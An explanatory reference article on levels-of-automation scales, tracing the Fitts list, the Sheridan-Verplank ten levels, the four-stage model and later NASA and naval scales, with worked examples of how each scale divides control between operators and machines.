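# Levels of automation: how scales rank human and machine control over decisions

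## What a scale of automation ranks

A level of automation is a step on a scale that ranks ways of dividing a task or decision between a human and a machine. The scale runs from a person working without help to a machine working alone. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Lawyers and social scientists later used such scales to describe software that advises officials, judges and doctors.

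All of these scales deal with which jobs people should do and which ones machines should do, a question older than the computers the scales usually describe.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a research plan on air traffic control by ten psychologists, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) listed six things that people did better than machines and five that machines did better than people.

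The psychologists judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Measurements supported some entries. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight and then showed them the instrument panel, the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They also compared people only with "present-day machines", which was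 a sensible qualification, since computers now learn general rules from examples.

Engineers call this division of labour function allocation. Read literally, the 1951 list gives a rule for it, which is to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that this rule captures the main regularity in what people have automated. But they defend it only as a theory that explains past choices, not as a guide for engineers.

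It is limited as a guide because it allows only two answers for each task. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer William Rouse, who asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could often do it acceptably. Dividing tasks this way can cause problems even where two answers seem enough. Lee and Seppelt point out in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that tasks depend on one another, so automating them one at a time can leave the operator (the person who works with the machine and can accept, change or stop its output) with an incoherent set of jobs that designers found too hard to automate. Bainbridge (1983) divided the remaining work into checking that the automatic system runs correctly and, when it does not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

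People are bad at monitoring. Fitts and the other psychologists had already warned that people with little to do for long periods grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who must step in during an emergency also needs to know what the traffic was doing in the minutes before it, and an inattentive monitor won't know this. The psychologists suggested that machines monitor people instead, though they also listed the weakness of human monitors among the hypotheses still to test.

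The same chapter contains something closer to a scale. It describes four possible control systems that differ in their "degree of human participation":

1. Fully automatic control, with no human operators.
2. Automatic control, with people watching and ready to take over.
3. Semi-automatic control, with people routinely performing certain critical functions.
4. Control by people, with machines to analyse, transmit and display information.

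Fitts offered the four only to illustrate the range of possibilities, but they shift the question from whether to use a person or a machine to how much of each to use. Later writers kept asking it that way. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) ask which functions to automate and to what extent, and rate four stages of a task separately.

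### Supervisory control

Computers made the question of degree hard to avoid, because a computer can take over part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Engineers wanted this for remote manipulators, for example. An operator who steers a distant mechanical arm over a slow link sees each movement late, so the safe method is to move a little, stop, and wait for the picture to update. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that researchers in the 1960s got around the delay by putting a computer with its own sensors at the far end and having the human send it goals instead of individual movements. For Sheridan, the useful question is how humans and robots can cooperate, and framing the matter as one versus the other is simplistic.

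In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare this to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets back a summary of the results.

A simple example is a lift with doors that close automatically and a human attendant. When the attendant sees a passenger about to step in, they press "door open" and the doors reverse. The attendant does nothing to the doors for most of the day, but still has control over them.

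Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle of five activities in any such job: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. In the lift, planning means knowing which floors the passengers want, instructing means pressing the buttons for those floors, monitoring means watching the doorway, and intervening means pressing "door open". An attendant learns by noticing that the doors catch people with luggage and starting to hold them earlier. A power station has the same cycle, with far more to do in each activity, and the division of work between operators and machines can vary with the event. In the nuclear plants of the early 1980s, electronics triggered the main safety systems when something went badly wrong, and operators followed up. Operators managed milder faults themselves from start to finish, so the same plant could be highly automated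 for one kind of fault and barely automated for another.

In a looser sense of the term, the computer may control nothing itself and mainly interpret information and advise the supervisor. Algorithmic decision support is close to this sense. It is software that supplies information, scores, options or a recommendation to a person who is formally the decision-maker.

### The steps of a decision

To say how much of a decision a machine makes, one has to break the decision into parts. Fitts and the other psychologists used three: assembling the information, committing to a course of action, and communicating it to others. A finer version has seven steps. When two aircraft are due at the same runway at the same moment, a controller can change an aircraft's speed, lengthen its path, or hold it at another altitude.

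| Step | If a person does it | If a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The controller asks both pilots for position and speed | Radar and a computer track both aircraft |
| List the options | The controller thinks of ways to separate them | The computer generates every workable change of speed, path or altitude |
| Narrow them | The controller rules out the slow or risky ones | The computer keeps the three with the least delay |
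| Choose | The controller picks one | The computer picks one |
| Approve | A supervisor or the controller confirms it | The computer checks it against the safety rules and passes or blocks it |
| Carry out | The pilot flies the new course | The autopilot flies it |
| Report | The pilot radios that the aircraft is on its new course | The system displays the new course and arrival time |

Either a person or a machine can do each of the seven steps, regardless of which does the others. That gives 128 ways to divide the decision, not counting those in which a person and a machine share a step. Many of these would make little sense, but some only seem odd at first. For example, Fitts recommended for safety that a machine approve a human's choice, using equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. A scale of ten levels therefore includes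 only a small selection of the possible arrangements, chosen by its author.

### What "control" covers

Much confusion about these scales comes from the word "control", which people use to mean doing the work, having the authority to decide, or being told what happened. In manual work, all three usually fall to the same person, but automation separates them.

Work and authority can be separate, as with lift doors that the machine closes but the attendant can overrule. The strength of that authority depends on when the person can use it. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the human approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the human vetoes it in time. The machine may do the same work in both cases, but if the operator is distracted, it will act only under management by exception.

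Being told what happened matters just as much, as the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows. According to Lee and Seppelt, the ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its planned course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours while the error grew, and they missed the lights on shore and the change in the colour of the water. They could have altered course at any point, so a rating based only on who was entitled to steer would have put them firmly in charge. They had formal control, the power that the rules or the interface give a person, but almost no effective control, which is the difference a person actually makes to the outcome.

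### Whose autonomy, and whose decision

"Autonomy" is similarly confusing because writers use it to mean different things for machines and for people. Lee and Seppelt define a machine's autonomy as the degree to which it acts without the operator's knowledge or chance to intervene. They distinguish this from its authority, which is how far it can influence the system and override others. Software that highlights targets on a screen has little autonomy by this definition, because the operator can still see everything else. Software that filters the screen has more, because the operator sees only what the filter leaves.

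Human autonomy is a person's ability to act on their own reasons and judgement. It depends on the job and the employer as well as the equipment. Lee and Seppelt mention a workplace where night-shift operators had more freedom to make decisions than the day shift, and used it to learn to manage the automation better. A rating of the equipment alone would not capture that difference. So more autonomy for the machine does not by definition mean less for the person, and whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

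The person whose control a scale ranks may not be the person the decision affects. The lift attendant is the operator, while the passenger in the doorway is affected but has no button to press. If the attendant sees the passenger and lets the doors close anyway, the attendant's control is intact but the passenger is left outside. A driver using cruise control fills both roles, but in public administration they nearly always belong to different people. If a benefits office lets its caseworkers overrule a computer's recommendation, human control increases on most scales, but that control belongs to the caseworker. The applicant gains only if the caseworker uses it well.

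### What an ordered scale can express

A scale of automation is an ordinal scale, meaning that its numbers show only the order of the levels. Level 4 is more automated than level 3, and level 3 more than level 2, but those two gaps need not be equal, and level 4 is not twice as automated as level 2. Any other set of numbers that kept the same order would work as well.

Because the scale only puts levels in order, averaging them is not meaningful. Suppose the four air-traffic arrangements are numbered from 1 (people in control, with machines to help) to 4 (fully automatic). Airport A runs its departures at level 1 and its arrivals at level 4, while Airport B runs both at level 2. The averages are 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so A seems more automated. If the same four levels are relabelled 1, 5, 6 and 7, their order is unchanged, but A's average becomes 4 and B's becomes 5. B now seems more automated,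 although nothing at either airport has changed. Direct comparisons between levels still hold after relabelling, for instance that A's arrivals are more automated than B's.

Even the order of the levels is clear only in some cases. If a machine does everything it did before and takes on one more of the seven steps, everyone would agree that automation has increased. But suppose one computer only lists the options for separating two aircraft, and an autopilot only flies the course a controller has chosen. Neither machine does everything the other does. To rank them, whoever designs the scale has to decide whether proposing the options counts for more than flying the aircraft, and readers can't tell from the scale's numbers that anyone made that decision.

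## The Sheridan-Verplank scale of ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank devised their scale while studying underwater robots at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory between March 1977 and June 1978. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory. The scale takes up three pages of their 188-page report, most of which covers the vehicles, their cameras and mechanical arms, the software for controlling an arm, and how well people operate one from a distance.

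### Why the computer would not do everything

Divers were close to their maximum working depth, and going deeper put their lives at risk and required costly support equipment. Remotely operated vehicles could replace them, but the vehicles gave a poor view in murky water, and their arms were slower and clumsier than human hands. Computers were quickly becoming smaller and cheaper, so Sheridan and Verplank looked at which parts of the work a computer could take over.

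Sheridan and Verplank ruled out a fully automatic vehicle for the time being. A fixed machine can do a task that never varies, but many underwater tasks do vary and need something more intelligent. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes Sheridan and Verplank's explanation that they had neither such robots nor "the understanding to build such devices". Failures under the sea are also very expensive, which favors cautious designs. They thought the quickest and most reliable approach was to add modest computer help to the vehicles and leave at least the higher-level planning and decision-making to people.

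Sheridan and Verplank thought operators would still be needed even with better robots. They predicted that computers would eventually replace people in some functions and increase the demands on them in others, making good interaction between people and computers more necessary.

In the same laboratory, T. L. Brooks was building a system along these lines called SUPERMAN. It let an operator teach a mechanical arm a job by moving it into position and pressing buttons. To teach it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm's hand on the nut, recorded the position, and then entered commands to grasp with a set force, rotate the hand half a turn, and pull. If the arm met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program sent the arm back for another turn. Otherwise, the program ended. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick, or stop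 everything with a button.

This job is hard to rate at a single level of automation, but each decision within it is easy to rate separately. The operator decides which nut to remove without any help, and the computer decides whether the nut is off yet without human input.

### The original table

Sheridan and Verplank rated decisions separately. The title of their table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". Suppose a submersible has found a sunken instrument, and the arm could grip it in twelve places, including the handle, the cable and points on the frame. Choosing where to grip is one such step. Finding the instrument and deciding when to lift it are separate steps.

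This limit changes what the top of the scale means, because almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 10 in the original is full autonomy for one step, and a vehicle could reach it for gripping while a person made every other decision of the dive. Their example is the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles. The cars were supposed to find their own way around a course, and in that sense they were fully autonomous, but they could not have gone to the shop to fetch groceries.

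For each level, the original table has a description in words, a column for what the human does and a column for what the computer does. It uses six functions:

- requesting options
- getting options
- selecting an action
- approving the action
- starting the action
- telling the human what happened

Arrows between the two columns show which function leads to which. At level 1 the operator gets the options, selects one and starts the action. In the example, the operator looks at the video, works out where the arm could grip, picks the handle and moves the arm. At level 6 the operator requests options, and the computer gets them, selects one and informs the operator in time to stop the action.

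The columns also allow only the human to request options and only the computer to tell. Johnson and colleagues infer from this that the human begins the activity and has an unstated duty to keep watching it. A computer that noticed the instrument on its own and suggested picking it up would not fit the columns. The six functions also omit stopping, although level 6 depends on the operator being able to stop the action.

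Sheridan and Verplank did not think they had listed every possibility. A footnote to the table mentions that other variations exist.

Writers disagree about how many levels this table had. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that the framework originally ranged from fully manual to fully automated and that ten levels came later. Others correctly credit all ten to the 1978 report. Johnson and colleagues reproduce level 6 of the original table and some text from level 8, and they explain what level 10 covered. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues applied the existing ten levels to each of four stages of a task. The ten levels are easy to misdate because the list most people know comes from that paper.

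### The condensed list

That list reduces each level to a line or less. The table below paraphrases it and applies it to the sunken instrument.

| Level | What the computer does | Gripping the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the possible grips and chooses one |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen shows all twelve grips |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three grips |
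| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows only the handle |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The arm grips the handle once the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | The arm grips the handle after 20 seconds unless the operator presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The arm grips the handle and a message appears |
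| 8 | Acts, then informs the human if asked | The arm grips the handle and the operator can ask what it did |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human if it decides to | The arm grips the handle and a message appears only if the computer rates the grip as risky |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The arm grips the handle and the operator hears nothing about it |

The condensed list is much easier to remember than a three-page table, but it loses some of the table's content. Every line describes the computer, and the arrows and the column for the human's functions are gone. The versions that Johnson and colleagues and Cummings print also omit the restriction to a single step and the footnote about other variations. Authors who copy the list often label the ends "low" and "high", which makes it look more like a measurement.

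The wording of level 6 also changed, almost to its opposite. In the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the condensed list the human has a "restricted time to veto". A system that gives the operator two seconds to look at the grip meets the condensed description but not the original one. Most later authors use the condensed wording, so they put any system with a deadline at level 6, including the Patriot missile system, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch.

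### What changes from one level to the next

From level 2 to level 4, the computer shows fewer and fewer options. The human still makes the choice and starts the action at all three levels, so the operator keeps the same formal control but may have less effective control. Suppose the computer cuts twelve grips to three and wrongly leaves out the handle, the only grip strong enough to take the instrument's weight. An operator who relies on the list will choose freely among three bad grips. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues doubt that getting the options is always a lower level of automation than selecting one. The filter may determine the outcome if the human has no other way to find out about the missing options. It matters much less if the operator can also see the instrument on the video, but the scale gives both situations the same number.

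Level 5 is the first level at which the computer carries out the action, once the operator approves it by pressing a button. At level 4 the operator still has to move the arm, and could just as easily move it somewhere else. Level 5 is management by consent, but the list doesn't specify what happens if the operator refuses. The computer might suggest its second choice, show all twelve grips, or leave the operator to work the arm by hand. Working the arm by hand takes a lot of effort, so an operator who is short of time may approve a mediocre grip to avoid it.

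Level 6 is management by exception. The computer does the same work as at level 5, but the arm goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

Suppose, for example, that the computer suggests 100 grips, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. The operator is busy and checks only 80% of each kind, but judges those correctly. Under management by consent, the arm makes only the 72 good grips that the operator approved. Under management by exception, it makes all 90 good grips, plus the 2 bad ones that the operator didn't check. The 18 extra good grips outweigh the 2 bad ones if a bad grip does less than nine times as much harm as a good grip does good. That is probably true when the arm is picking up loose rocks, but it may not be when the arm is holding an instrument that might fall into a trench.

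The length of the deadline also matters. If the operator has time to check only half of the suggestions, the arm makes 5 bad grips instead of 2, but the system is still at level 6. These figures assume that the operator is equally attentive under both arrangements, which may not be true of real operators.

At level 7 the human can no longer stop the action beforehand. How much this matters depends on whether they can undo it. An operator who learns that a robotic arm has gripped a cable can open the hand and try again, so level 7 may be quite safe for gripping. An operator who learns that a missile has left its launcher can do little about it. The scale ranks these two systems equally, although the human can correct the outcome only in the first.

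Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the computer tells the human. In all four, the computer selects the grip and moves the arm without asking. An engineer could move a system from level 10 to level 7 by adding a message to the screen, without changing the software that selects the grip or moves the arm.

The message can still be valuable, because the operator may control the next step. If it reports that the arm is holding the instrument by its cable, the operator can decide not to lift. Its value depends on how people and computers behave, so the order of levels 8 and 9 is doubtful. At level 8 the operator can always find out what happened by asking, while at level 9 the computer decides whether to inform them, which seems to give them less control. But if a busy operator at level 8 never asks, and the computer at level 9 reports every grip that is likely to slip, the operator at level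 9 will know more about the grips that matter.

A move up the scale can mean fewer options, less authority, a deadline, or less information for the human, depending on where it happens. Even a single system's rating is hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues distinguish between a machine that can do a task without help and a machine that is free from outside direction. Their example is a slightly altered level 6, in which the computer does all the task work but only at the human's request. The machine is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second, but a reader could take its rating of six out of ten to mean that it is about half autonomous.

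### What the scale leaves out

Many computers help people decide without offering any options. A sonar system might sharpen the picture of the seabed and outline the sunken instrument, leaving the operator to think of possible grips. This is more than level 1, where the computer gives no help, and less than level 2, where it offers a complete set of options. A software practitioner writing on Smart Data Collective in 2011 was surprised to find no level for such systems, given how common they are. The gap is serious for algorithmic decision support, since a program that gives an official a risk score but no recommendation falls into it.

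The same writer objected that the scale ties the number of options to the way the computer acts. In the condensed list, approval and vetoes appear only after the computer has settled on one option, but a system could also offer several options and let the user veto its default choice. A satellite navigator could show a driver three routes and start along the first one unless the driver picked another within ten seconds. It would offer a few options, as at level 3, and go ahead by default, as at level 6.

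A computer might show all the options, a few, or one. It might then leave the action to the human, wait for approval, go ahead unless someone objects, or go ahead and report afterwards. Levels 2 to 7 cover six of these twelve combinations. The navigator is one of the six that are missing. Some of the other missing combinations would also be sensible designs, such as a computer that shows three grips and carries out whichever one the operator approves.

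The scale also has no level at which the computer checks and can veto the human's choice, although the human can approve or veto the computer's. It therefore leaves out the kind of equipment Fitts had proposed more than 25 years before Sheridan and Verplank wrote their report, which would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

The scale also leaves out joint work on a solution. Suppose the operator tells the computer to avoid the cable and disturb as little mud as possible, and the computer finds two grips that do both. The operator moves one of them ten centimetres along the frame, and the computer checks that it will still bear the weight. Neither produced the final grip alone, so there is no good answer to who got the options or who selected the action. Cummings and Bruni, in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation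 Decision Support Systems*, treat this kind of collaboration as distinct from a level of automation and built a separate taxonomy for it.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing control, where the human and the computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control, where one hands a task over to the other. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the same choice for cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. The levels fit trading much better than sharing, because the table assigns each function to one column or the other.

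### How literally to take the levels

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the scale as a response to the popular belief that a system was either automated or not. A rough list of steps is enough to refute that belief, even if the list has gaps or two neighbouring levels are in the wrong order. Critics complained that the scale gave engineers no guidance on how to use it in design. Sheridan replies in the book that the original report was never meant to give any, and that a list of levels can take many forms.

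In *Function allocation*, Sheridan (2000) expressed surprise that the published descriptions of the scale "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues think this may be because researchers applied a scale meant for a single step to whole systems and to teams of people and machines. By 2018 Sheridan was also objecting to newer scales. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that levels of automation were never "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

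Michael Rayo, an associate professor at Ohio State University, makes a similar complaint in an online post, *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?* He argues that human-factors researchers spread a tidier version of the levels than the early reports contained, and that computer scientists then accepted it without question. In Rayo's view, many AI developers now treat a level as a goal and as a reliable description of how a machine performs, when it describes only the most the machine can do. Cummings agrees that nobody intended the levels as rigid design criteria, but credits them with giving engineers who had little training in human behaviour a way to picture the possible designs and a language for arguing about them.

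Sheridan's disclaimers fit the 1978 report, which has a narrow title and a footnote about other variations. They are harder to apply to the version of the scale that most people have read, which is in the 2000 paper he co-wrote. That paper's abstract offers "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated" and to what extent, so an engineer who found the ten levels there had good reason to think they were meant for design.

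## One level for each stage of a decision

The model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 separately rates four stages that engineers can automate independently: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A sonar program that outlines a sunken instrument and leaves the operator to work out how to grip it has no level on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, but in this model it rates fairly high for acquiring and analysing information and at the bottom for the other two stages.

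### The four stages

| Stage | What it covers | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing, monitoring and bringing things to a person's attention | The controller asks pilots where they are | Radar tracks every aircraft and the screen shows the relevant ones |
| Information analysis | Working out what the information means, including predictions | The controller judges which aircraft will come too close | The computer projects every flight path and lists the conflicts |
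| Decision and action selection | Choosing what to do | The controller thinks of a change of course | The computer picks a change of course |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | The pilot flies the new course by hand | The autopilot flies it |

The condensed list of ten levels mostly describes the last two stages. NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski point out in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003) that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how to execute it. A system that moves from level 4 to level 5 therefore becomes more automated only in how it carries out decisions.

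Even four levels can be too few to describe one system. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software that helps people explore data through charts. One tool in the review offers users several possible changes to a chart, but also has a simpler module that recommends only one. The tool therefore has two levels within the decision stage alone, depending on which module the user opens.

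### The same decision level with different analysis

Suppose two simulators for training air traffic controllers each show 30 aircraft. The plain simulator displays every aircraft's position, height and speed, and trainees work out for themselves which ones are heading for each other. The predictive simulator projects the flight paths and lists the pairs that will come too close. Neither suggests how to resolve a conflict, so the trainee has to think of a change of course and radio it to the pilot. Both are therefore at level 1 for the decision. They differ only in analysis, which is manual in the plain simulator and highly automated in the predictive one.

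Thirty aircraft make 435 pairs, which is too many to check one by one, so trainees on the predictive simulator mostly look at the pairs on the list. Over a course they face 2,000 conflicts, and the computer lists 1,900 of them. It misses the other 100 because it relies on flight plans, and some pilots descend earlier than planned. If the trainees resolve every conflict they know about but notice only a quarter of the unlisted ones, they miss 75. Trainees on the plain simulator, who spot 90% of conflicts without help, miss 200.

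The predictive simulator gave the better result, but it also largely determined which conflicts the trainees missed. They had formal control over those 75 pairs, since they could have redirected either aircraft at any time, but they lacked effective control because they never knew there was a choice to make.

As with the shortlist of grips, this matters less if the trainee can still see what the computer left out. But a simulator that shows all 30 aircraft and highlights the listed pairs gets the same decision rating as one that hides the aircraft that aren't listed.

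A computer can also influence a choice without hiding anything. If it ranks conflicts by urgency, its programmers had to decide whether two aircraft that will pass dangerously close in one minute are more urgent than two that will collide in six. A trainee who works down from the top of the list applies the programmers' judgement, perhaps without realising it. An algorithm that gives an official a risk score but no recommendation likewise automates much of the analysis and none of the decision.

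The boundary between the two stages can disappear if the operator has to follow a rule. If trainees must separate every pair on the list, the computer's list determines which pairs they separate, and the trainees decide only how. An engineer could truthfully rate the software as analysis, but in practice it would be making part of the decision.

Some newer scales deliberately leave out analysis. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that maintain computer services, ranks a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. The survey treats an agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries as more capable, but not as having gained any authority to change things. This is a sensible way to rate the damage an agent could do directly, but it is less useful for judging who controls the repair, since the engineer may choose a repair based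 on whatever the agent looked up.

### Choosing a profile

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help engineers decide what to automate and how much. They argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. The first test of a design in their procedure is therefore how it affects human performance.

The engineer first picks a stage and a level for it. For air traffic control, they might pick the analysis stage and propose that the screen show only the pairs of aircraft that the computer predicts will conflict.

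Next, the engineer asks what this would do to the operator. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) lists four things to consider:

- **Mental workload.** It should fall, because the controller no longer has to project dozens of flight paths.
- **Situation awareness**, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. It may get worse, because the controller stops following aircraft that are not on the list.
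- **Complacency.** The controller may stop checking for unlisted conflicts if the computer is usually right.
- **Skill degradation.** A controller who has not had to predict a conflict for a year may do it badly on the day the computer fails.

The engineer might decide that the last three problems outweigh the benefit of a lighter workload, and lower the level so that the screen shows every aircraft and highlights likely conflicts.

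The revised design then has to pass a second set of tests, including how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do. *Designing automation for human use* also includes how easily the new system would fit with the others. These tests can overturn the earlier answers. Suppose the computer assesses 2,000 pairs in a shift, 10 of which are really heading for a conflict. It highlights all 10, but also 2% of the rest, or about 40. Four out of five alerts are then false, and the controller's workload may increase.

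The engineer could make the computer less sensitive, but then it might miss a real conflict. An unnecessary check takes a few seconds and a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, so it may be better to accept the false alerts and give the controller fewer aircraft. After either change, the engineer has to estimate the effects on the controller again.

The engineer repeats this for the other stages. The answers for one stage can depend on the levels of the others. For example, with automatic analysis, a controller may still understand the traffic well enough if they choose the changes of course themselves, but not if the computer chooses those too.

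The procedure is a good list of things for engineers to check, but it includes no method for weighing the results against each other. If a design halves the workload but slowly erodes a skill, two careful engineers could disagree about whether to build it. Parasuraman recognised part of this problem and called for research to combine the qualitative tests with mathematical models of how people use automation.

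David Kaber, who had helped develop a rival taxonomy, questioned whether the model was useful for design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. Wickens relies on the "degree of automation", which increases when any stage reaches a higher level and when automation extends to later stages. A single degree is easier to use than a profile, but to compare two very different profiles, someone still has to decide how much more automation of analysis equals one extra level of automation in decision-making.

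### Two earlier repairs

Victor Riley's *A General Model of Mixed-Initiative Human-Machine Systems* (1989) was an earlier attempt to fix the single scale. It gives a machine two ratings, autonomy and intelligence. Autonomy is what the machine may do, and its 12 levels run from nothing, through roles such as adviser and assistant, to acting alone. Intelligence is what the machine can take into account, and its 7 levels run from raw data to predictions of what the operator will do. Together they give 84 combinations.

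Riley's grid rates a machine's intelligence separately from its autonomy, which the ten levels do not. A device that cuts the power whenever a motor passes a fixed temperature has a lot of autonomy and very little intelligence, while a program that infers what a pilot is trying to do but only offers advice has a lot of intelligence and very little autonomy. However, the grid doesn't show which stage of a decision the machine handles. Two advisory programs could have the same ratings even though one filters the pilot's information and the other suggests a manoeuvre.

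*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) keeps a single scale of ten levels but defines each level by whether the human, the computer or both perform each of four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option, and implementing it.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
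| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
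| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Supervisory control" is narrower here than in general use, since it names only level 9.

The table uses "both" to show joint work, which the Sheridan-Verplank table did not. At level 4, for example, the human and the computer can each add options. The table also shows what changes from one level to the next, and some changes return control to the human. From level 6 to level 7, the human regains sole charge of selecting but can no longer add options. Endsley and Kaber still rank level 7 as more automated, so here they gave more weight to who generates the options than to who selects one. That fits the example of the trainees, who could choose freely but only among the conflicts they knew about. Someone who cared more about the final choice could reasonably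 swap the two levels.

Four functions with three possible performers each make 81 combinations, and the taxonomy assigns levels to ten of them. The predictive simulator doesn't match any of the ten. It shares the monitoring with the human, who performs the other three functions alone. At level 2, the nearest match, the computer also helps with implementing. The four-stage model can describe the simulator because its profiles don't all have to fit into a single ranking.

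### Observe, orient, decide, act

Military writers often break decisions down using a cycle devised by the American strategist John Boyd, in which a person or a force observes the situation, orients itself by interpreting what it has observed, decides and acts. These steps closely match the four stages. According to Proud and colleagues, the cycle adds two things that a spacecraft designer needs. A decision can lead to a new observation or more analysis instead of an action, and background processes such as the guidance system keep running until someone or something overrides them.

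Proud and colleagues were working on flight-management software for a planned NASA spacecraft and found no standard method for choosing how autonomous to make it, so they wrote a separate eight-level scale for each step of the cycle. The scale for observing separates highlighting from filtering, which the four stage names don't do. At level 4 the computer shows everything and highlights what is relevant, while at level 5 it shows only what has passed its filter. They warn that the same number means different things on different scales, so a 5 for acting doesn't have the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting.

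The scales also differ slightly on where deciding begins. Proud and colleagues count listing the options as orienting and ranking them as deciding, while the ten-level list treats offering options as part of the decision. Two engineers could therefore give the same software different profiles even if they agree on everything it does.

To pick a level, the NASA team wrote a questionnaire with 35 questions for functions in the deciding step. The answers produce two limits, the highest level people would trust and the level with the best balance of costs and benefits. Designers use the lower of the two. If the trust limit is 4 and the cost-benefit limit is 6, they build to level 4 or try to raise trust through tests and training.

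One example in the questionnaire shows why trust might be low. An engine is due to shut down in 20 seconds, and the computer's first choice for an emergency landing is Morón in Spain. A human can see that Zaragoza is better by taking into account the remaining 20 seconds of thrust and the secondary engines that will then ignite. The computer switches to Zaragoza only after the shutdown.

The questionnaire put numbers on the kind of judgement that Parasuraman and colleagues asked for, but the team had not yet calibrated them. A result of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale, so designers could use the results only to compare functions. In the results, deciding was the least automated step in every phase of flight. Proud and colleagues link this to NASA's long practice of leaving most decisions to people, so the result may partly reflect habit. *Methodology for prototyping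 increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes a similar tool that NASA later created for its Crew Exploration Vehicle.

Rating each function separately is especially important for weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes that a definition should name the functions a weapon performs without human input. It treats a weapon as much less worrying if the weapon automatically tracks a target that a person has already identified than if it automatically finds a target that a person then tracks. Each weapon automates one of the two functions, so counting automated functions would not distinguish them.

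*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) extends the NASA scales to teams of people and uncrewed boats. It gives each of the eight levels a name, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, and a picture of who is responsible for what. It also labels each level by whether the human is in the loop (actively involved throughout), on the loop (monitoring and able to intervene) or out of the loop.

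The researchers, from the Dutch organisation TNO, built one interface at level 4 and another at level 6. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that became steadily more urgent, and preferred different levels in different situations. The team then designed a mixed version, which two more experts tried. In this version, the boats gather and interpret information at level 6, though the operator can still open an unfiltered view. The boats propose ranked actions at level 4. They carry out routine manoeuvres on their own but handle dangerous ones at level 4.

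The 2000 model and the 2003 scales already allowed different levels for different steps. The new work adds a vocabulary that engineers and naval officers can share, and a reusable design for one kind of mission. Four experts are too few to show that the mixed version works better, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits.

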